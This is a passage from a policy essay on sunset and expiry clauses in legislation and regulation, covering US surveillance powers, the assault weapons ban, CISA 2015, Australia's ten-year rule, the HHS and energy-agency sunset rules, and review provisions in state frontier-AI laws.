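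The powers were next due to expire on 1 June 2015, and they lapsed after Senator Rand Paul blocked a short extension. A day later Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection of phone records. Four earlier renewals had passed without revealing the bulk collection to the public. But once the leak had revealed it, the expiry date meant that supporters of the powers could not keep them simply by preventing a vote.

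The three powers lapsed again in March 2020. Both chambers passed bills to restore them, but the versions differed, and President Trump threatened a veto. Congress did not restore the powers that year, although investigators could still use them in cases already open. As in the three-body example, large majorities in two of the bodies were not enough to renew the powers.

### The assault weapons ban

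In September 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on making certain semi-automatic weapons, and magazines holding more than ten rounds, for civilians. People could keep and sell weapons and magazines made before the ban began.

In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year extension of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill protecting gun companies from lawsuits, but then defeated the bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal but did not press Congress to pass one, and the House leadership never brought one to a vote. The ban ended on 13 September 2004. A permanent ban would very probably have survived, since its opponents would have needed the Senate and the president to agree to repeal it.

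Congress had evidence on the federal assault weapons ban before it expired. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper and colleagues concluded that renewing the ban would have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure. This was partly because Americans still owned millions of large magazines from before the ban, so its full effect would take years to appear. The finding could support either ending a law that had achieved little or extending it until the old magazines became scarce. The House never had to decide between the two because its leaders avoided a vote.

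### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. It had a ten-year term. The law has support in both parties, and in 2025 a House committee voted unanimously to renew it until 2035, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But it expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown.

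Rand Paul, who now chaired the Senate committee responsible for the law, refused to allow a long renewal unless it included an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In 2015 he had used an expiry date to force a change in the surveillance powers that were expiring, but this amendment had nothing to do with sharing information about cyber threats, the subject of the expiring law.

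The law has since depended on short extensions attached to spending bills.

| Date of extension | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lapsed for six weeks in 2025 and for a few days in early 2026. The February 2026 extension applied retroactively to 30 September 2025 (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). In November 2026, business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, which legislators treat as essential to pass (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). At the start of December, the law was due to expire on the 11th.

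The expiry date has not produced a better law. The February extension changed only that date, according to Inside Privacy. Michael Daniel, who leads an organisation that companies use to share threat information, told Roll Call that the law's definitions need updating for AI. One gap concerns distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Daniel asked for a medium-term renewal of the existing text to give Congress time to update it. The repeated deadlines have taken attention away from revising the law.

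### Australia's ten-year rule

Australia routinely sets expiry dates for delegated legislation, the detailed rules that ministers and agencies make under powers from Parliament. Under the Legislation Act 2003, most of these rules expire on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of their registration. Each ten-year cycle therefore has 20 expiry dates, and if rules were spread evenly, about 5 percent would be due to expire on each date.

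Several features reduce the risk that rules will expire by accident. Eighteen months before rules are due to expire, the attorney-general gives Parliament a list of them. The attorney-general can also delay an expiry by up to two years, or move related rules to a common date within five years so that an agency can review them together. Some rules are exempt, including many that support agreements between the national government and the states.

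The main difference from the American federal cases is that the minister or agency that made the rule can usually replace it without a new act of Parliament. Either chamber can later strike the new rule down, but neither has to approve it first. In the invented example, one body with a 0.7 chance of favouring the rule would renew it with probability 0.7 instead of 0.343, unless a chamber then objected. Rules are therefore less likely to lapse by accident, but an agency can also more easily remake its rule with little thought, for the same reasons that American agencies left their own rules unchanged in look-backs.

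The system gives every covered rule a date on which someone must decide whether to keep it, whereas American agencies skipped many of their section 610 reviews. But ten years is a long time for a fast-changing technology, and the expiry date does not require anyone to collect data in the meantime.

### How well the criticisms hold up

The most common criticism is that renewal becomes automatic. Congress extended the surveillance powers four times without change, and agencies in four of Baugus and Bose's 11 states always survived. Idaho Freedom Foundation quotes a study that found Idaho's agency rules "more or less automatically extended" under yearly review. But a high renewal rate is weak evidence by itself, because most agencies may deserve to continue. A better test is whether renewal improves the agency or law. It does so more often in Texas than it did when Congress renewed its cyber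 law. The obvious difference is that Texas starts its reviews well before the deadline and has staff to carry them out, while Congress mostly extended the cyber law in spending bills that it had to pass for other reasons.

Accidental lapse is a real danger, but only some of these lapses were accidents. House leaders knew the weapons ban would expire when they refused to hold a vote on it. The cyber law is the clearest case of a law lapsing despite broad support. The damage seems to have been modest. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how much information companies shared without a long-term renewal, though that is one person's impression. Retroactive renewal repaired some of the legal harm, but it cannot undo a physical injury that happens while a safety rule has lapsed. For such rules, Texas's practice of giving an agency a year to close would be more useful, because legislators can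 correct a mistake while the agency still works.

Repeated lobbying clearly happens. In Texas, a review of the agency that regulated telephone companies became a fight over whether to deregulate them. Gersen's account of what laws are worth to interest groups helps explain this. Suppose a law gives an industry a benefit v every year, and the industry values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's. A permanent law is then worth v ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10v, while a three-year law with no prospect of renewal is worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v = 2.71v. The industry should spend less to win the shorter law, but legislators can offer it repeatedly, so total spending could rise or fall.

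Baugus and Bose looked for signs that legislators exploited this. Of the 25 states with information, five gave the majority party more weight on the deciding committee than it had in the legislature, four involved legislative leaders, and only one did both. This evidence is indirect because it does not cover donations or meetings with lobbyists.

Lobbying also fails sometimes. Florida ended its regulation of trucking companies under its sunset law in 1980 despite strong opposition from the Florida Trucking Association, according to an account in the files of the Alaska Legislature. The trucking companies were defending a system that protected them, and the nursing homes in Texas were defending an exemption. Expiry dates gave their opponents a vote they could not otherwise have got. But an expiry date can also put a safety rule at risk, because businesses that want to end the rule need only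 block its renewal.

The cyber law offers some evidence on whether expiry dates discourage investment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that the short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to plan. Daniel thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share information or sharing more, while existing members carried on, but nobody has measured how many organisations held back.

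Most of this uncertainty came from the short extensions. Gersen expects businesses to treat a long temporary law much like a permanent one until its end approaches. The cyber law ran for ten years before its first expiry date, then had three more within 15 months. Banks, utilities and other industries now want its protections to last until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their request suggests that businesses can plan around an expiry date if it is far enough away, though they may have asked only for what they thought Congress would accept.

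## Expiry dates for agency rules in the United States

Australia's ten-year limit on delegated legislation comes from an act of Parliament. Congress has set no such general limit, and both Trump administrations tried to create one without legislation. The first attempt would have put an expiry date on almost every regulation of the federal health department, but it never took effect. The second, for energy rules, has taken effect at two agencies, mostly for rules that nobody uses any more.

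### The health department's sunset rule

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates food, medicines and hospitals, among other things. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, it published a rule called *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (SUNSET).

The rule required the department to assess, about once every ten years, whether each regulation had a significant economic impact on many small businesses or other small entities. If it did, the department also had to carry out the kind of review that section 610 already required. A regulation would expire if the department failed to complete the assessment or a required review.

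A regulation would expire at the end of the fifth year after the sunset rule took effect, the tenth year after the regulation was issued, or the tenth year after it was last checked, whichever came latest. If the sunset rule had started in 2021 as planned, a regulation from 1995 would have expired at the end of 2026 and one from 2018 at the end of 2028. The department could have kept the 1995 regulation until the end of 2035 by checking it in 2025. The department's first draft had allowed only two years for old regulations, according to Hogan Lovells' *HHS Publishes Final SUNSET Rule With New Exemptions and Timelines*. The final version exempted only about 1 percent of the department's active parts of the Code of Federal Regulations, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Finalizes SUNSET Rule, Placing Thousands of Regulations at Risk of Invalidation* (2021) reports.

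HHS justified the threat by citing its own poor record of reviewing and updating rules. It had planned 83 reviews in 2012 under President Obama's order and finished 33 by the end of August 2013. Between the order and that date, it issued 247 rules. In 2019 it used AI software to search its regulations and found that 85 percent of those created before 1990 had never been edited. Staff had put off corrections, leaving nearly 300 citations to sections that no longer existed and more than 50 provisions that required people to submit paper documents in three or four copies.

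An old regulation that nobody has edited has probably been neglected, but it may still work well, so the lack of edits is only weak evidence of harm. HHS also cited a 2005 study by the White House budget office, OMB, which compared forecasts with later results for 47 rules. Agencies had estimated the ratio of benefits to costs to within about 25 percent for only 11 rules. They had overestimated it for 22 and underestimated it for 14. HHS admitted that such samples might not be representative, but argued that errors this common justified checking every regulation, including those that drew no complaints.

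That is a sensible way to look for effects that emerge slowly, but the check began with a regulation's effects on small entities, as it does under section 610. HHS could therefore have kept a regulation that mainly affected patients for another ten years without finding out whether it had helped or harmed them. The economist Michael Greenstone had proposed combining automatic repeal with an independent board to evaluate regulations. HHS adopted automatic repeal but rejected the board, partly because only the health secretary can legally repeal many of its regulations.

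### Why the department withdrew it

Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued on 9 March 2021, two weeks before the rule was due to start. HHS, by then under President Biden, postponed the rule twice and withdrew it effective 26 July 2022, according to Department of Health and Human Services (2022). No court had ruled on whether the rule was lawful.

In its withdrawal notice, HHS said that the rule had "legal defects" and would have had "considerable negative repercussions" for many groups, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *HHS Formally Withdraws SUNSET Final Rule* (2022). The Daily Intake's *SUNSET Rule Withdrawn* (2022) reports that HHS also concluded that its original analysis had significantly understated the resources needed. In 2021 the department had promised to do the work "at little cost", though it accepted that staff might have somewhat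 less time for new regulations.

The promise was doubtful because HHS had about 18,000 regulations. Checking them all over ten years would have meant about 1,800 a year, or 35 a week, and more than that in the first five years because of the backlog. This pace is only loosely comparable with the 33 reviews HHS had finished by August 2013, partly because many regulations might have needed only the short check, but the department would still have had to work much faster than it ever had.

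The American Academy of Family Physicians warned that this workload would divert staff from urgent public health work during the Covid-19 pandemic (AAFP's *Administrative Simplification Win* (2022)). The American Hospital Association expected it to cause confusion and program failures, according to Jercich's *HHS releases final rule requiring once-a-decade regulatory reviews*. Both warnings were forecasts by organisations subject to the department's regulations, and the department's own two estimates of the work were also forecasts. The rule never operated, so nobody knows how many regulations would have lapsed.

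### Executive Order 14270

In April 2025 President Trump ordered ten agencies and parts of agencies to put conditional sunset dates on existing energy and environmental rules. The ten include the Department of Energy, the EPA, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity markets and gas pipelines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The order calls this "zero-based" regulation because an agency has to justify each rule afresh instead of assuming it will continue.

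Each agency had to issue a sunset rule by 30 September 2025, and the listed regulations would expire a year after that rule took effect. An agency can extend an expiry date by up to five years at a time, after asking the public about the regulation's costs and benefits. New energy rules must also expire within five years unless they reduce regulation, according to S&P Global.

The order makes two large exceptions. It applies only "to the extent consistent with applicable law", and it excludes "regulatory permitting regimes authorized by statute". The table shows what three of the agencies did.

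| Agency | Regulations chosen | Sunset rule took effect | Expiry unless extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC | 53, less one dropped after a comment | 5 December 2025 | 5 December 2026 |
| NRC | Several unused or duplicate provisions | 8 January 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
| NRC | Aircraft impact rule | 8 April 2026 | 8 April 2027 |
| Department of Energy | 21 parts of the federal code | Withdrawn on 9 July 2026 | None yet |

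Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump administration moves to curb energy regulation; BLM nominee stands down* quotes Trump as expecting unextended rules to expire by 30 September 2026, but the earliest expiry date at the three agencies was more than two months after that deadline.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave a reason for each regulation in *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025). Seventeen of the regulations set procedures under parts of a gas law that Congress had since repealed. Another governed a transition that ended in 2005. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Streamlines Rules with Sunset Provisions* says the changes mean "not much" for two kinds of filing.

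In *The Sunset Rule* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) interpreted the order's exceptions so broadly that the "vast majority" of its regulations fell outside the order. The agency then added some regulations that it considered outdated, though the order did not cover them. These included a set of hearing procedures that had never been used and a process for early site reviews that the agency had last used in the 1970s.

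The Department of Energy's list was more contentious. It included a program to protect contractors' employees, rules on research misconduct and guidelines for the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. The department issued it as a direct final rule, a shortcut for uncontroversial changes. An agency must withdraw such a rule if it receives significant objections. The department received them and withdrew the rule four days before it was due to take effect. An identical proposal was still pending in July 2026, with no date for a decision, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

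### The aircraft impact rule

The most important choice by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concerned a 2009 safety rule. The rule requires companies that design new reactors to assess what would happen if someone deliberately crashed a large airliner into one. The NRC first listed the rule's expiry date among the uncontroversial changes, but removed it after six submissions from private citizens, state agencies and an academic organisation raised significant objections. In April 2026 it gave the rule an expiry date after all, and replied to the objections in *The Sunset Rule* (2026).

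The NRC had argued that newer regulations already covered the danger from aircraft crashes. Critics answered that one of these, a rule on accidents more severe than a plant is built to withstand, dealt with the response after a crash and not with the design of the reactor. The NRC agreed that this rule and the 2009 rule had "slightly different objectives", but said that the newer one did cover fires and explosions from aircraft and that the 2009 rule had never been necessary for adequate protection. It also pointed to better airport security and stronger cockpit doors, which make an attack with an aircraft less likely.

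The comments changed the agency's reasoning but not its decision. In December the NRC had said that the rule's cost "would not be justified" by the extra safety. By April it said only that the justification was "not clear". It also accepted that, without the rule, some existing plants could alter features designed with aircraft in mind, subject to the NRC's ordinary controls on changes.

The NRC estimated the rule's costs in 2009 but never quantified its benefits. Now that the rule has an expiry date, a finding that the balance of costs and benefits is unclear can end it. This puts any rule against a rare disaster at a disadvantage, because its costs are usually much easier to count than the disasters it prevents.

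### Can one rule put an end date on thousands of others?

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, generally requires an agency to repeal a rule by the same process it would use to adopt one. The agency has to publish its reasons and consider public comments. Courts can overturn decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", including a change of policy that contradicts the agency's earlier findings if the agency doesn't explain why.

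Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* raises two objections to the health department's approach. The department would have repealed regulations by letting them expire, without explaining why each one should go or allowing comment on its repeal. It would also have added end dates to thousands of existing regulations at once, without considering why it had originally made each one permanent. An agency that puts an expiry date in a new rule avoids the second problem, because it can justify the date along with the rest of the rule.

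HHS defended the sunset rule by noting that it had invited comments and held a public hearing, so people could object to automatic expiry before it began. Many of the statutes behind its regulations also allow HHS to repeal those regulations. The department argued that section 610 had required reviews for 40 years and that milder methods had failed to produce them. Carter administration officials had rejected expiry dates in 1978 because an agency cannot drop a regulation that a statute requires. HHS replied that this was no reason to spare regulations from expiry when a statute merely permits them.

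The critics have the better argument about the health rule. A hearing on 18,000 regulations cannot consider the merits of each one, and the department's reasons concerned its own habits, so they applied equally to useful and useless regulations. Section 610 requires a review but does not say that a regulation should expire if it is not reviewed. Brookings did not predict how a court would rule, though.

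FERC and the NRC have a stronger case because they named each regulation and explained why they no longer needed it. The NRC also claimed that the president's order was sufficient justification by itself, since it left the agency without "any discretion" over whether to issue a sunset rule. That argument is less convincing because the order requires agencies to follow existing law and, as the NRC noted, does not require them to repeal any particular regulation.

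The objection to repeal by silence still applies when an agency gives reasons at the start. One commenter on the Department of Energy's rule argued that regulations could expire even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. The aircraft rule, as worded in eCFR, the online federal code, has the same weakness. It ends on 8 April 2027 "unless" the NRC decides to extend it after inviting comments, so the wording requires the NRC to invite comments only if it extends the rule, though the NRC has promised to ask the public before that date. FERC counted the 30-day comment period on its sunset rule as the public's opportunity to discuss the listed regulations, more than a year before they were due to expire.

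Brookings suggests that agencies protect new rules by stating in them that the rules are not intended to lapse automatically if forecasts prove wrong. A later administration would then have to explain why it disagreed. Courts have not settled whether such a statement would work, or whether an agency can lawfully apply automatic expiry to existing rules in bulk.

### Does the threat produce better reviews?

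The best evidence that expiry dates make agencies review their rules comes from the states. HHS cited a 2010 report by Jason Schwartz of the Institute for Policy Integrity, which found that state sunset provisions had led on average to the repeal of 20 to 30 percent of existing regulations and changes to another 40 percent. Federal look-backs changed a much smaller share of rules. But Schwartz also called sunset reviews perfunctory and wasteful in the report, and he opposed the HHS rule. HHS replied that the report gave little evidence for this criticism, and traced it to a 1996 article that had warned of perfunctory reviews only where agencies lacked resources. State reviews of whole agencies also seemed to depend on having enough staff.

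At FERC and the NRC, the threat of expiry has fallen mainly on rules that the agencies were content to lose. Agencies under Obama's order similarly chose many of the reviews that were easiest to finish. Removing obsolete regulations saves people from reading them, but it reveals little about the effects of those still in use. The health rule would have prevented this selectivity by covering nearly all of its department's regulations, but the department later said it had underestimated the workload.

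The health rule also would not have made it easier to amend regulations, which is the hardest part of reform. HHS would still have had to go through a full rulemaking to amend a regulation after a review, while letting it expire would have taken no work. An overstretched office might therefore have let a flawed but useful regulation lapse, or kept it unchanged after a hurried check. HHS expected courts to prevent careless reviews, because each review would have had to withstand a legal challenge. Both outcomes are plausible, but neither has been observed.

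Accidental repeal is also mostly a prediction, but even a low error rate could cause it. If HHS had missed only 1 percent of its checks, 180 regulations would have expired without anyone deciding that they should. FERC, which had only 53 regulations to check, has already made a small mistake of this kind. In February 2026, with ten months to spare, it removed an expiry date that it had wrongly attached to a natural gas rule, according to PolicyRisk's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled “Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting* (2026).

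## Review and expiry provisions in American AI laws

Both Trump administrations tried to put expiry dates on federal rules, but the states that regulate frontier AI have not done the same with the safety duties they impose. California and Illinois set no end date, and lawyers' summaries of New York's law mention none. All three instead require yearly reports, and the duties stay in force regardless of the reports' findings.

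The table draws on the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and published summaries of New York's RAISE Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The technology department on definitions, the emergency office on incidents | A new office in the financial regulator | The emergency management agency, after consulting the attorney general |
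| Subject | Three definitions; incidents | AI safety | Incidents, new developments and any changes the law needs |
| Main evidence | Outside advice and recent research; incident reports | Incident reports and company filings | Incident reports, audits and company filings |
| First report | January 2027 | 2028 | January 2029 |
| Who can change the duties | The legislature | The legislature, with some rulemaking by the office | The legislature |
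| What a company must renew | Nothing | A disclosure statement, every two years | A disclosure statement, every year |

The disclosure statements in the last row, which name a large developer's owners and contacts, expire even though the laws requiring them do not. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not build or run a frontier model without a current statement, and the state can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to file one.

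### California reviews who is covered

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, lists due dates up to 2039 but no end date.

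The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, along with advice from industry, academics and others. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover a model, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. These aims conflict. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers plan ahead, but outsiders often cannot check it. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would follow the risk more closely, but a developer might not know whether the law covered a model until after training it. The criteria therefore seem to favour keeping a compute threshold, even if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

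The department can only advise, and SB 53 does not require legislators to vote on its advice or reply to it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" from 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final law, only legislators can change who is covered, and they must pass a new statute to change even one number. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its compute threshold without a new statute.

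The three definitions determine who must follow the law. "Critical safety incident" is not on the department's list, although that definition may be too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face. The department also does not have to look for side effects or examine whether the duties work.

The department's first report is due the same day the yearly incident summaries begin, so it cannot rely on a published summary. The emergency office may share individual reports with other state agencies but does not have to, so the department could make its first recommendations without seeing any data collected under the law.

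### Illinois reviews the whole law, but later

The Illinois agency can recommend changes to any part of the law. It will also have more evidence than California's technology department, because developers must send it redacted copies of their yearly audits and regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments in machine-readable form, which should make them easier to compare from year to year.

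The agency that receives this information also writes the review. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have had the state's technology department review definitions and standards. The final arrangement gives the reviewer better data but has the usual weakness of self-review, since the agency might have to report that its own incident form was too vague.

Developers do not have to adopt a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. The first report is due a year later, so the agency will have at most one round of audits, some of which may arrive too late to use. The European Commission will have a similar shortage of evidence for its 2028 reports.

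Even good data will not isolate the effect of Illinois's framework requirement, because large developers have had to publish similar frameworks under California's law since January 2026. If safety practices improve in 2028, the improvement could also come from California's earlier requirement, the new Illinois audits or ordinary competition.

The Illinois agency charges large developers for the cost of administering the law and divides the bill among them. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* describes a similar charge in New York, while SB 53 contains none. Federal agencies named lack of time and staff as the most critical barrier to their own reviews, so dedicated funding could help a great deal, but only if the agency spends some of it on evaluation as well as processing forms.

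### New York gives an agency more power

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators pass amendments they had agreed on with her, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

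In January 2026, before the final amendments, Alston & Bird described the department's task as setting standards for model safety, transparency and incident reporting. If the first incident reports were too vague to compare, for instance, the office might be able to require standard categories without waiting for the legislature, but it could not change a definition set in the statute.

The office must also publish a yearly report on AI safety, starting in 2028 according to the article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Such a report could describe every serious incident of the year without assessing whether the law had prevented other incidents or caused other problems.

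Reviewers will learn less than usual from comparing states, because these laws are so similar and cover the same few companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But a developer covered by all three laws will have to meet the 72-hour deadline from January 2027, so reviewers cannot tell by comparing states whether the shorter deadline works better.

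### The rules that companies revise themselves

These laws leave much of the detail to documents that the companies write. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and handles risks from internal use. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53 does not set particular standards for the framework's content.

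In California and Illinois, the developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No legislature or agency has to approve the change, so the developer can update its framework as the technology changes. A company that discovers a new kind of attack could change its safeguards the same week.

The same freedom lets a company weaken its safeguards. Suppose its framework requires extra security once a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company changes the threshold to helping an expert make one. It must explain the change and not mislead the public about it, but it does not have to persuade an official that the change is safe. An Illinois auditor would then check whether the company followed the weaker version.

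A reviewer could still use the published versions to record each year how many changes tightened a safeguard, how many loosened one and what reasons the companies gave. A series of small relaxations, none alarming on its own, would then become visible. Neither the California nor the Illinois law requires anyone to keep such a record, but it would take little work because only a few companies publish these documents.

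### California's auditor laws

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognising these auditors and procedures for suspending those that fall short. The law does not require AI companies to hire them.

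An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, auditors propose their own tests and methods when they apply to the agency, which decides whether the auditors are competent. The agency must review its criteria "regularly" and revise them as technology and professional practice change. It can do this without new legislation, unlike the Department of Technology under SB 53. But "regularly" sets no date, so it would be hard to tell when a review was overdue.

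Recognised auditors must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and any changes in their governance, funding or application details. They need not include their audit findings, so legislators may not learn from the reports whether AI companies' safeguards have improved.

The companion law requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws from January 2029 to first join a public register and meet standards of independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The public can report misconduct by registered auditors. The register will open a year after Illinois's audits begin, and California has no general requirement that frontier developers be audited. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards such requirements.

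Building the auditing profession first is sensible, because an audit requirement is of little use without competent auditors. It also lets legislators learn from voluntary audits before making any compulsory. They will learn more if they ask for the findings, perhaps in combined form to protect trade secrets. But companies that volunteer may be safer than the rest, so their results would be a poor guide to the whole industry.

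### Colorado replaced a law before it applied

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Developers of these systems and businesses using them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

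In August 2025 legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they repealed and replaced the law's duties through Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original duties never applied, so nobody could measure how much discrimination they prevented or what they cost in practice. They would have produced some evidence themselves, because they required businesses to assess their systems' effects and check them for discrimination every year.

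Legislators could still have gathered other evidence. Researchers can measure discrimination without a new law by sending hiring software pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. Such tests would have shown how large the problem was, though not whether the duties would reduce it. Businesses that had started to prepare could have supplied invoices and staff hours, which are better evidence than a forecast of costs. New York City had required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, so Colorado could also have studied how employers there responded.

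Officials could test the complaint that a law is unclear by giving 20 lawyers the same descriptions of 50 AI systems and asking which ones the law covers. If the lawyers disagreed about half of the systems, the definition would need work, but the complaint would be much weaker if they disagreed about only two.

Legislators instead relied largely on negotiation and predictions. A state task force that included businesses and consumer advocates reported in February 2025 on where these groups agreed and where they might compromise. Consulting them is a reasonable way to find confusing definitions and impractical deadlines, but legislators cannot learn from it whether a duty of care would protect job applicants. The groups that would have to pay for a rule also have reason to predict high costs.

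Federal pressure may also have influenced Colorado's final decision. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to roll back or narrow their laws. But it cannot explain the Colorado governor's objections in 2024 or the postponement in August 2025, which both came before it. The order also did not stop Illinois from later passing its frontier law.

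The approaching start date forced legislators to act, much as an expiry date would have, but with the opposite default. The duties would have begun if legislators had done nothing, so opponents needed a new law, and they got one twice. The EU likewise postponed its high-risk duties just before they were due to start. New York also amended the RAISE Act before it applied, mainly to bring it closer to California's law.

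Changing a law early can prevent harm if its faults are clear from the text. But repeatedly changing it before it takes effect denies legislators the experience they need to settle disputes about it, and teaches companies that waiting may be cheaper than preparing. Legislators could reduce these problems by starting the record-keeping duties on time and postponing only the disputed ones. To evaluate its new law, Colorado would need baseline data from before May 2024, when businesses could first have started preparing for the old one.

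### What expires in federal proposals

Members of Congress have also proposed time limits for AI policy. The effect of an expiry date depends on which provisions expire, and the best-known proposals would not have ended safety duties.

| What expires | If legislators do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A safety duty | Companies may stop taking the precaution | None in the California or Illinois frontier laws |
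| An exemption | Companies must follow the usual rule again | Waivers under the proposed SANDBOX Act |
| A ban on state regulation | States can regulate again | The proposed ten-year moratorium |
| A reporting duty | The activity continues but the data stop | California's list of government AI systems |

The moratorium was part of a large budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. For ten years, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save it with a version that left states some room to protect children and online privacy, according to DC Journal. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn, but dropped the idea.

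Supporters of the proposed ten-year ban argued that companies should not have to follow dozens of different state laws, and the time limit made the ban look more modest. But its expiry would only have allowed states to protect the public again. States without an AI law in 2035 would have had to start writing one, while those that already had one could have resumed enforcing it, but with definitions ten years out of date. Reviewers can estimate a law's effects by comparing states with different laws. The ban would have removed those differences, so Congress would have learned little during the ten years.

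The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that hinder them. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. If officials did nothing, the waiver would end and the ordinary rule would apply again. That is a safer default than a sunset clause under which the rule itself expires if officials miss the deadline to renew it.

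Waivers could also produce useful evidence if officials recorded what happened to companies with and without them. But companies would choose whether to apply, and the more careful ones might be more likely to get approval, so the comparison would be biased unless officials granted waivers at random among suitable applicants.

State laws also contain an exemption that ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. If the federal rule later falls below that standard, the office must withdraw its approval. This exemption avoids duplicate reports, but it prevents a lasting gap in reporting only if the office notices that the federal rule has changed.

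A reporting duty can also expire. California's technology department must send legislators a yearly report on the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use, but only until January 2029. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 719* (2025) shows that the state Senate voted in January 2026 to extend this to 2032. If the duty lapses, agencies can keep using the systems, but legislators will lose the yearly record just as it becomes long enough to show a trend. A reviewer should ask who uses the data before the reports stop, since an end date makes sense if nobody reads them.

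The more recent federal debate is about replacing state laws with a national one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the draft as an attempt to adopt the approach of California, New York and Illinois at the federal level, with some additions. By then the duties in California's law had applied for five months, New York's had not started, and the Illinois governor had not yet signed that state's bill. The states' agreement was therefore evidence that the approach could win votes, but it did not show whether the approach worked.

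If Congress passes a national law with safety duties that expire, its drafters will need to make any block on state duties expire on the same day. Suppose the law imposed federal duties for five years but blocked state duties permanently. If Congress then failed to renew the federal duties, neither set would apply. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so California could not fill the gap by itself. If the block instead expired with the federal duties, California could enforce SB 53 again, unless the state had repealed it.

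## Whether AI safety rules should expire by default

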